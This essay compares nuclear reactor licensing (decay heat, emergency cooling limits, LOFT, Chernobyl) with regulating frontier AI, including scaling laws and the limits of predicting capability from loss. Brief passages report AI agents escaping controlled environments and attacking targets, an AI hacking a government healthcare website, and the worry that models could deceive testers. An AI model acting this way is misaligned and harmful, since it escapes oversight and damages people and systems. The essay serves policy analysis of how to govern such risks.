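# What nuclear reactor safety regulation depends on, and whether advanced AI meets those conditions

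## Reactor hazards, general-purpose AI and the case for comparing them

Governments use licenses, design rules and inspections to try to keep nuclear power reactors from harming workers and neighbors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactor safety in the United States, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation does so in Britain. Nobody may run a power reactor in either country without a license, and the license holder has to show that the plant is safe enough before it starts and for as long as it runs. Since about 2023, some engineers, lawyers and AI company staff have proposed similar regulation for the most capable AI. Others think the two technologies are too different for the same tools to work on both. Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that most public comparisons of AI with nuclear technology concern weapons. Power reactors have different regulators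 from weapons and pose a different kind of danger.

### How a reactor makes heat, and why it can harm people

A power reactor uses heat from splitting uranium atoms to turn water into steam, which drives a turbine. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, a form of uranium whose atoms split easily, the atom breaks into smaller pieces and releases more neutrons, which split other atoms in a chain reaction. According to the NRC's *What is a chain reaction*, most of the energy is released as the motion of the fragments, which heat the fuel by colliding with neighboring atoms and making them vibrate. The more atoms split each second, the hotter the fuel gets.

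Operators control the rate with rods of a material that absorbs neutrons. Most reactors today are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries the heat away and also slows the neutrons down, so that they split more atoms. (If the water gets too hot or boils away, the reaction tends to weaken, a built-in feedback that licensing calculations make use of.)

The danger of a light-water reactor comes from the radioactive fragments left behind when atoms in its fuel split, not from a nuclear explosion, which the fuel cannot produce. The fragments' radiation can damage human cells or cause cancer over time, as the NRC's *What is nuclear energy* explains. A core that has run for months holds a large stock of these fragments, but they hurt nobody outside the plant as long as they stay inside the fuel.

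Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments left by fission keep decaying and releasing heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives the usual figure as roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, so a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts the starting level at 6 to 7% and says it falls below 1% within a day. For the same reactor, 1% is still 10 megawatts, released inside a closed steel vessel. To stay safe, the reactor therefore needs water to carry heat away from the core for a long time after shutdown. If the water stops doing so for long enough, the fuel overheats and breaks down. Engineers call this core damage when the overheating is severe enough that large amounts of radioactive material can escape the fuel.

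Four barriers stand between that material and the public:

- The fuel itself is a ceramic pellet about the size of a fingertip, and it traps most of the fragments where they form.
- Long metal tubes, the cladding, hold the pellets in a stack and seal in the gases that leak out of them.
- The tubes stand in a thick steel reactor vessel.
- Around the vessel goes the containment, a building of concrete and steel with walls three to five feet thick by the NRC's account.

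*How Nuclear Reactors Work*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, also treats the cladding and the vessel as forms of containment, because they serve the same purpose as the building. But uncooled fuel can damage all three in turn. The heat bursts the cladding, molten fuel can eat through the vessel, and steam and gas raise the pressure in the building. This is why so much of reactor safety depends on pumps, pipes and electricity for cooling.

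### How training produces a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a model trained on broad data that can do many tasks its developer did not specify individually. Its developer does not design each part for a purpose they can explain, as a reactor's designers do.

Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish. A computer then has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds of training, the computer adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to produce answers that graders prefer, or solutions to programming and mathematics problems that pass a check.

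The developer chooses the shape of the network, the data and the measure of success. Nobody writes the part that translates Turkish or the part that finds a bug in a web server, and no design document shows where in the parameters those abilities are. Interpretability research tries to fill this gap after the model is built, by inferring from its internal numbers what it is computing. So developers learn much of what a model can do by running evaluations, which are tests of the finished model.

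People who want reactor-style rules for these models mostly worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means someone uses a model to do damage they could not have done alone. Gibbons mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks on key infrastructure, and points out that the harm happens downstream, after release, when many people have access to the model. Reactors have no real counterpart to this, because a reactor hurts people when it fails, whereas a model that helps plan an attack may be working normally.

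Loss of control is closer to a reactor accident. An AI system does something its developer did not want and cannot stop. The system would most likely be an agent, which acts on computers without step-by-step instructions. Small cases have already happened. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarizes an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI's safety staff. The essay describes incidents since the start of that summer in which agents escaped their controlled spaces and attacked a variety of targets. Robinson fears that much more capable systems will escape in the same way, and he describes the labs as a bad place to "grow artificial minds". Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, cites an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

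### Five preconditions

A precondition is something that must be true of a technology or its industry for a regulatory tool to work on it. A driving test, for example, works only because someone who drives well during the test will usually drive well afterwards. If people's driving ability changed unpredictably from day to day, the test would protect no one, however strictly examiners gave it. The tools of reactor regulation also depend on preconditions, at least five of which matter for AI.

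1. Stable physics. Before granting a license, a regulator checks calculations of how hot the fuel will get and how high the pressure will rise in a set of accidents. The calculations are worth having because water, steel and uranium will behave next year as they behaved in the laboratory. With AI, the matching question is whether anyone can work out how a model will act in a situation that nobody tested.
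2. Failures that people can list. Pumps stop, pipes break, valves stick, operators misread gauges. Analysts who estimate how often accidents should happen begin with a list like that, and whatever they leave off it drops out of the estimate. It is not obvious what the list would look like for a model that accepts any request in ordinary language.
3. Few operators, all of them identifiable. A license binds whoever holds it, and the owner of a reactor is hard to miss. Only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, exist at any time. But some developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run or change such an open-weight model.
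4. Hardware that inspectors can examine. An inspector can measure the wall of a pipe and compare it with the thickness the design calls for. The company that holds a model can read every parameter to the last digit. The trouble is that nobody has a table of what the digits ought to be.
5. Experience that stays relevant, because designs change slowly. A lesson from a stuck valve is useful for as long as plants go on using that valve.

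The case for adding slow change to the other four comes partly from nuclear specialists. Sofia Guerra, who wrote a 2025 report on nuclear regulation for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, credits the safety of nuclear power to time spent on licensing and on "learning from the things that go wrong" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*). Learning this way takes time and requires a technology that stays fairly constant. Nuclear development often takes ten to twenty years, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*. Robinson, by contrast, wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, or one every three or four months, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).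 People may learn little about this year's model from last year's incident if training has changed the thing that failed, but they may learn a good deal if the causes of failure carry over from one model to the next, and they can find out whether those causes do.

All five conditions can be met to varying degrees. Regulators may also have created some of them through their demands on the industry.

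### Who wants the comparison and who rejects it

Few of the people who invoke reactors want the whole regulatory apparatus for AI. They want different pieces of it.

Heidy Khlaaf, who works on the safety of critical systems, wants AI regulation to borrow nuclear power's engineering practices. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) starts from the principle that failures compound, however small they are. Nuclear regulators therefore set rules for each component of a plant, even the concrete, which could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Khlaaf's example of compounding, from outside the nuclear industry, is a tiny software bug that led to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Khlaaf argues that AI companies cannot prevent the harms their products already do, such as algorithmic discrimination and cheaper disinformation, so it would be a mistake to believe they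 have the technical basis for handling larger ones. The methods that nuclear engineers use for hardware, software and data already exist, and AI labs could adopt them now for high-risk uses.

Khlaaf opposes a general license for AI, though. That idea came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had called for a federal agency to license models above some threshold of capability while also complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate OpenAI's existing systems. Khlaaf argues that because AI systems consist of ordinary software and hardware, a licensing scheme broad enough to cover them would impede computing in general and restrict access to its basic components to a privileged few.

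The point about ordinary components is true, but it also weakens Khlaaf's own proposal. Rules for components protect people near a reactor because engineers can roughly predict how the plant will behave from how its parts behave. A language model also runs on ordinary chips and code, but the behavior people worry about depends on its learned parameters, which standards for chips or code barely cover.

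Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson's essay urges AI companies to adopt the redundant safeguards and patient planning of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake does not end in catastrophe. Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the companies have no idea how to work this way but that people in other industries do. According to The News International, Robinson attributes the problem to the company's culture rather than to a missing rule. A regulator would find it much harder to require care than to require backups and written procedures. Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by saying it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

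Three weeks later, Bhardwaj also proposed starting with the companies. Bhardwaj describes them as hostages of one another, because one reckless firm puts pressure on the rest to follow, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for firms in that position regulating themselves. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate AI companies, require reports from them, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein names the NRC in the first line, alongside the federal agencies for the environment and consumer finance. Licensing is central to the NRC's work, but Sunstein writes only that the commission might have that power, and adds, "This is not clear." Most of the other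 powers would work without stable physics or a catalog of failures, though they do require companies that the commission can find.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis made the best-known case that nuclear technology and AI differ too much to be governed the same way. They were answering proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to military use. The inspectors can do this because even tiny amounts of uranium and plutonium leave measurable traces. AI is software with uses everywhere, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain.

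This argument only partly counts against reactor-style licensing. A licensing authority mostly waits for operators to apply and spends little time looking for secret reactors. Open release does matter, because it multiplies the operators. But Afina and Lewis recommend a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments of each product, which is not far from licensing. The drug regulator relies on trials, and it has approved many medicines whose workings nobody fully understood. If it is the better model, that is probably because it can work without anything as dependable as reactor physics, not because it demands less of companies.

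Afina and Lewis also wrote, in June 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and Khlaaf took a similar view that October about the prospect of human-level AI. The escapes of 2026 make it difficult to keep calling loss of control hypothetical, though they do not show that AI could wipe out humanity.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a later version of the objection. It argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules made sector by sector. That could be right even if some tools from reactor regulation would work for AI.

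Sophia Hatz (2025), a researcher at Uppsala University, argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful despite their differences. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation, which covers reactors. The differences Hatz finds in these works are familiar, and include AI's intangible software, its speed, the dominance of private companies and the difficulty of verification. An analogy can still supply concepts, make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss, and serve as a warning. Finding that a policy worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI because of a particular difference also teaches us something about AI.

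The 43 works Hatz included don't show how much support the analogy has, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, and many of the sharpest critics published in magazines and newspapers. The argument about learning from differences is still persuasive, but Hatz's examples of it come from nuclear weapons and plans for international control. The works on domestic regulation are newer, and Hatz calls them "quite optimistic". They recommend that developers demonstrate safety against thresholds fixed in advance, that a single outside body have a clear mandate, and that companies report incidents. They acknowledge that a model is a black box and that its safety goals may be ambiguous, but they tend to recommend adapting the nuclear or aviation tool, which assumes that enough of it would still work.

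## How a reactor license turns known physics into limits

Before a reactor may run, the company that wants to operate it has to imagine a set of accidents, calculate how each would unfold, and show that the fuel would stay cool enough to keep its radioactive material in. Engineers call this deterministic licensing. The plant has to survive every accident on the list, and the company doesn't get to argue that one of them will probably never happen. (Estimating how often accidents should happen is a different tool, and a later one.)

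### From an imagined pipe break to an operating limit

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until 1975, had almost no accidents to learn from when it began licensing power reactors. Its staff instead identified the worst accident that could realistically happen and required designers to prove that the public would be safe if it did. For a light-water reactor, they chose a complete break in the largest pipe of the cooling system, with water pouring out of both broken ends.

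That pipe break is still in the rules. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers breaks of every size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe. Regulators added other accidents over the years, such as a sudden surge of power or a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. An accident on this fixed list is a design-basis accident. The list traditionally comes from the NRC's own review manual, and NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the agency proposed in July 2026, concedes that it suits large light-water reactors better than newer designs. (The newer Part 53 rule, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, speaks of "licensing-basis events" instead.)

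Next, under the single-failure criterion, the analysts assume that the one piece of safety equipment whose loss would do the most harm also breaks. They assume that the plant has lost power from the grid too. A plant with two emergency pumps passes if either could cool the core alone. If it needs both, the designers have to add a third. Analysts can apply the criterion without knowing how often pumps break, which was an advantage in the 1960s, when nobody knew. The criterion offers much less protection against a single cause that disables both pumps.

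A computer program, which engineers call a code, then divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. The rule lets companies use a realistic model if they compare it with experiments and add enough margin for uncertainty that the plant would very probably stay within the limits. They can instead use the pessimistic assumptions in the rule's Appendix K. One is that the reactor is running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident starts, and another is that decaying fission fragments give off 20% more heat than the values in a 1971 engineering standard.

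The analysts compare the result with fixed numbers:

- The cladding may get no hotter than 2,200°F.
- Hot steam may turn no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness into oxide at any point.
- The hydrogen from that reaction may come to no more than 1% of what the cladding around the fuel would give off if all of it reacted.

The core must also stay in a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to keep removing heat for as long as the radioactivity makes it necessary. In the 2007 safety analysis for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the calculated peak cladding temperature in the worst break was 2,110°F, 90 degrees below the 2,200°F limit.

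Finally, the assumptions become rules for running the plant. If the calculation assumes that no foot of fuel rod produces more than a certain amount of heat, that the emergency tanks are nearly full, and that a diesel generator starts within ten seconds, the license contains technical specifications that hold the plant to those values. It also sets a schedule of tests to check them and a deadline for fixing any shortfall or shutting down. The imagined accident also determines what engineers have to build. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines a plant's "design bases" partly as values derived from analyzing a postulated accident.

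Companies must also keep the calculation accurate after they have the license. If they find an error in the model, or change it, they estimate how much the peak temperature shifts. They must report a shift of more than 50°F to the NRC within 30 days and include smaller ones in an annual report. Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel, so 30°F up and 30°F down count as 60°F. The NRC wants to know how much a company has had to revise its model, even if the final temperature has barely changed.

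### The physics that makes this possible

A chain reaction would be nearly impossible to control if every neutron were released at the instant an atom split. A neutron in a light-water reactor lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second before an atom absorbs it, so there are about ten thousand generations each second. If each generation were 0.1% larger than the one before, power would grow more than 20,000 times higher within about a second, too fast for any control rod to counter.

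About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed. Certain fission fragments emit them as they decay, from a fraction of a second to about a minute later. As long as the reaction can't sustain itself without these neutrons, it can't grow much faster than they arrive. With the same 0.1% excess, power now takes more than half a minute to double, which gives motors and people plenty of time to respond. Engineers call this excess "reactivity" and compare it with the delayed neutron fraction of 0.65%. If reactivity rises above that fraction, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second.

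Light-water reactors also resist a rise in power by themselves. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which captures more neutrons as it heats up and so leaves fewer to split other atoms. This happens almost immediately because the fuel heats up first. A little later, hot or boiling water also weakens the reaction because it slows fewer neutrons. Engineers call the effect of steam bubbles void feedback, and in these reactors it is normally negative, which means more steam reduces power.

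In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* added a list of basic criteria to the rule requiring construction permit applicants to state their design criteria and design bases. Criterion 11 made it a legal requirement that, while the reactor is producing power, the net effect of its prompt, built-in feedback tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. The applicant therefore has to show that this feedback would start to counteract a surge before any person or safety system reacts.

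Feedback does nothing about decay heat, the heat from fission fragments after shutdown. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out a simple approximation for it in the 1940s:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a core that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, T is about 31.5 million. One second after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 0.032. The difference, multiplied by 0.0622, gives 6% of full power, or about 180 megawatts. A day later the first term has dropped to 0.103, and the same arithmetic gives 0.44%, or about 13 megawatts, which is still enough to boil away nearly six kilograms of water every second. After a month the core gives off about 4 megawatts.

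Licensing calculations use more exact tables that work the same way. The heat depends on what the fuel is made of, how much power the reactor produced and for how long, not on who built the plant, how competent the staff are or what they intend. An engineer can therefore correctly size a pump to handle it years before construction begins.

### Where 2,200°F came from

Such simple arithmetic could not show whether emergency water would reach the core in time. Until the mid-1960s, engineers generally thought that melted fuel would come to rest at the bottom of the steel vessel. Experiments then showed that it could melt through. According to a rather loose account in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the manufacturers disagreed about what to do. Westinghouse wanted a ceramic dish under the vessel to catch the molten fuel. General Electric preferred to spray water on the core before it melted,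 which would cost less but would need pumps, pipes and electricity to work during an accident. Emergency cooling was adopted, and the safety case for a big pipe break came to depend on it.

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested the idea on Semiscale, a small mock-up with electric heaters in place of fuel. Much of the water they injected flowed out through the break without cooling the heaters. The AEC kept the results quiet at first. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that capped the cladding temperature at 2,300°F, and opponents of individual plants began to challenge them in one licensing case after another. To take the dispute out of the individual cases, the AEC held a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ran into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned the AEC's staff and the manufacturers at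 length. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they didn't trust the codes. The transcript ran to more than 20,000 pages.

At the end of 1973 the commissioners lowered the cap on cladding temperature to 2,200°F. Cladding is a zirconium alloy that reacts with steam when it is very hot, which releases heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. The commissioners relied heavily on tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers exposed short rings of cladding to hot steam, cooled them, and pressed them until they broke. Rings that had stayed at or below 2,200°F could still bend a little if they had not oxidized too much, but at 2,400°F rings could turn brittle with less oxidation.

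Brittleness matters because the accident ends with cold water reaching very hot tubes, which could shatter if they are brittle. According to the NRC, the commissioners wanted to prevent tubes from swelling until they blocked the water's path, and pellets from falling into a heap that water could not easily cool. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis (2026)*, a history from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the limits on temperature and oxidation as surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape. (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system.) The AEC needed surrogates because nobody could calculate the forces on a fuel rod as the water came back. The NRC admits that it still has no absolute measure of how much strength would be enough. The commissioners required only that the tubes still be able to bend slightly, because a tube that can do so is very unlikely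 to shatter.

Appendix K treats the Semiscale tests in much the same way. It requires analysts of pressurized-water reactors to subtract all the emergency water that arrives while the escaping steam could still sweep it out of the break, even though some of that water might well reach the core.

### What LOFT found

When the AEC settled on its rule, nobody had tested the codes against a loss of coolant in a real reactor. Engineers built the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt pressurized-water reactor also in Idaho, to do this. Its core was about half as tall as a commercial reactor's, and it had fast-opening valves that could imitate a broken pipe. LOFT's first large-break test with nuclear fuel was in December 1978, five years after the AEC's decision.

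The cladding peaked at a little under 1,000°F, and at about 1,200°F in a second test at higher power. The codes had not predicted that, within seconds of the break, a surge of water would pass back through the core and cool the rods well before emergency cooling took over. Appendix K would not have let companies count on this cooling even if they had predicted it. If a spot on a rod dries out in the first phase of the accident, the rule forbids companies from modeling a return to the most efficient kind of boiling there for the rest of that phase.

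This did not prove that every plant would get the same cooling. Researchers argued about whether the temperature sensors on the outside of the rods had helped cool them. In 1982 the LOFT team repeated the break but let the main pumps slow down much faster, and this time the early surge did not protect the core. The cladding reached about 1,500°F, still some 700 degrees below the cap, but that margin does not carry over directly to commercial reactors because LOFT's core was short and its fuel fairly fresh.

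The licensing calculations erred on the side of caution, as intended, overstating peak temperatures, probably by hundreds of degrees in most cases. The codes had also failed to predict an important part of what happened, which should worry anyone who judges a model only by whether its answer is safe. The NRC took the results as evidence that it could allow more realistic models, and in 1988 it amended the rule to accept them with an estimate of their uncertainty.

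### What the limit missed

The margin in the temperature calculation did not protect against a mistake about the cladding. Since the 1970s, utilities have kept fuel in their reactors longer to get more energy from it. Cladding absorbs hydrogen as it slowly corrodes in normal service, and a research program that ran from 1997 to 2016 found that this hydrogen makes it become brittle sooner in an accident. The NRC now accepts that cladding could become brittle even if a plant meets both the temperature and oxidation limits.

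The pellets also turned out to be a problem. In April 2006, researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway simulated a loss of coolant on a piece of very heavily used fuel. The cladding burst, as expected, but a large amount of fuel came out through the hole. More than 40% of the fuel in that rod had turned nearly to powder. The commissioners of 1973 had assumed that pellets would stay inside burst cladding, which was probably true of the fuel used then. The Halden fuel had been used well beyond the limit for US plants, and NRC staff concluded in 2015 that operating reactors faced "no imminent safety concern" from this effect.

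The NRC has been slow to change the rule. Its staff sent the commissioners a revision addressing the brittleness findings in 2016, and the commissioners sent it back in 2024. Outsiders have also challenged the rule. Mark Leyse filed two petitions against the criteria, citing experiments on severely damaged fuel, and the agency denied both in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. According to an NRC notice, Ralph Meyer asked the agency in 2022 to remove the temperature and oxidation limits entirely.

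The July 2026 proposal revisits the problem as part of a much larger revision President Trump ordered in 2025. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, saying that it strips out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The existing rule would keep the 2,200°F cap, but companies could instead choose an alternative rule that requires them to account for the newer findings on brittle cladding. Under the alternative, the 2,200°F figure would appear only in guidance, and breaks above a certain size would no longer be design-basis accidents, so companies could analyze them less pessimistically. The NRC expects this to eliminate most or all of the calculated release of fuel from burst rods.

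The accident's category would change because the NRC considers breaks in large pipes much less likely than small breaks, but the fuel would be no less likely to crumble if a large pipe did break. The NRC's judgment may be sensible, but LOFT can't support it, because LOFT measured what follows a break, not how often pipes break. The agency had not finished this change by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on October 28 that the first major reactor rule to become final under Trump's order was a different one, which lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration projects.

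### Chernobyl

The worst accident in the history of nuclear power happened at Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, in a reactor governed by the same unchanging physics as any other. It was an RBMK, a design that uses graphite blocks to slow its neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The graphite slows neutrons even without water, while the water absorbs some neutrons that would otherwise split atoms. When the water boils away, the reaction can therefore speed up, and the added power makes more steam, which increases the power further.

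The design documents gave this void feedback as negative. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, reports that analysts later calculated that losing all the water, with the core in its usual condition, would add reactivity equal to four or five times the delayed neutron fraction. Adding more than that fraction is enough for the reaction to run away.

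The danger depended on how the staff ran the plant. A new RBMK core contained extra neutron absorbers, which the designers let plants remove as the fuel burned up. After that, the strength of the feedback depended heavily on how many control rods were in the core. The staff had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in, but they believed it was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had told them that the feedback became more dangerous with fewer rods. They also couldn't easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. Shortly before the explosion, the core held the equivalent of about eight rods, according to calculations cited by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

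The emergency shutdown also had a flaw. Each rod carried a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite replaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. On April 26, 1986, the staff were testing a turbine with nearly all the rods withdrawn and the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 in the test plan. As the pumps slowed, steam built up in the core, and then the rods went in. The IAEA's group thinks inserting the rods probably made an already bad situation destructive, although it says nobody can be certain what started the surge.

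Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the rod flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. Apparently many people thought that the conditions in which the flaw would matter could never arise. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad was an earlier warning about local feedback, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it.

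In Vienna in 1986, Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators. The IAEA's safety advisory group largely adopted it in its first report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By 1992 the group had changed its mind about several of the supposed violations. For example, Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The group still thought the staff had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. But it now put much more weight on the design, which the Soviet authorities had approved even though it broke many of their own requirements. It judged that a proper independent review would surely have found the defects.

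That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but it is hard to dispute. The equations for void feedback were already known, and the measurement had been made at Ignalina. The Soviet Union lacked a regulator with the independence to demand the calculation and the power to act on it. An American applicant would have had to meet Criterion 11, which would have been very difficult with such strong positive feedback.

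### What stable physics gives a regulator

Stable physics lets a regulator learn about accidents that have not happened. The Oak Ridge researchers could compress a ring of metal in Tennessee and learn something about a reactor in Arizona that had not been built yet. Stable physics also keeps warnings valid. What the staff at Ignalina found in 1983 applied to every reactor with the same control rods, and it continued to apply during the three years in which nobody acted on it.

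Known physics also lets analysts use a deliberately inaccurate licensing model, provided they know which way each error pushes the answer. This takes some care even for reactors, because the pessimistic assumption depends on what is being calculated. When analysts calculate how hot the fuel gets, they assume low pressure in the containment building, because low pressure makes it harder to refill the core. When they check whether the building will hold, they assume high pressure. They can switch because they understand both effects. Anyone licensing an AI model against pessimistic assumptions would first have to know which assumptions are pessimistic.

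Even when the physics is known, people must still choose which accidents to analyze, recognize when the fuel has changed enough to make an old limit unsafe, and make sure a chief engineer fixes a control rod. The existing equations could already describe a total loss of alternating-current power and a reactor's failure to shut down on command, but the NRC added requirements for these accidents only after operating experience and risk studies had shown that its original list was too short.

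## How far a trained model's behavior can be predicted

The engineers at Palo Verde could calculate a peak cladding temperature for a pipe break that had never happened. Before a long and expensive training run, an AI developer can calculate how well the finished model will predict text, and the result is often nearly right. A regulator would rather know whether the model could break into a hospital's computers or would deceive the people testing it, and the calculation is not much help in predicting either.

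### Forecasting the average error

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." An engineer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the word a 50% chance and 2.3 if it gave 10%. Engineers average this error over a large body of text that the model did not train on and call the result the loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

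Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the training run. The inputs are the number of parameters (N), the amount of training text (D, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. For the usual designs compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer who picks any two has fixed the third. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this curve:

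L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the training run, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms add up to about 1.94. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.89.

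Developers train a series of small models, fit such a curve to the results and extend it to larger models. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That is a long extrapolation by the standards of reactor safety. LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho, produced about a sixtieth of the heat of a large commercial core, and engineers still argued about how far its results applied to commercial reactors.

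The constants in the formula apply to one way of training on one kind of text, though, and developers keep changing both, whereas the boiling point of water at a given pressure is the same for every reactor vendor and every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. They used more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same result to a twelfth, and better model designs reduced it to a bit more than a quarter.

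### Equal losses, unequal abilities

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability, and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers and solved problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes more generally that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend at all on the stage that follows.

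That later stage matters a great deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that if the loss of the underlying model stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading closed models.

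Even within pretraining, the average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. A slight improvement at predicting commas may lower it as much as a large improvement at predicting the rare step that makes a proof work. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, rather than assume that a good result on one would extend to the rest. A model's tendencies are even harder to predict. The training text contains the words of both honest people and swindlers, and a model with a very low loss predicts both well. What the developer does after pretraining mostly determines which of them the model's own answers will resemble.

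Some of a model's abilities can be forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the amount of computation used in training, as long as the ratio of text to parameters stayed fixed. OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. But its report also described a reasoning task on which larger models had done progressively worse, until GPT-4 did very well. Such forecasts extrapolate from smaller models' results on an existing test, so they can't predict an ability that no small model has or that nobody has thought to test.

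### The break in the trend

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted other labs to adopt the measure so that they could agree on shared safety standards. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

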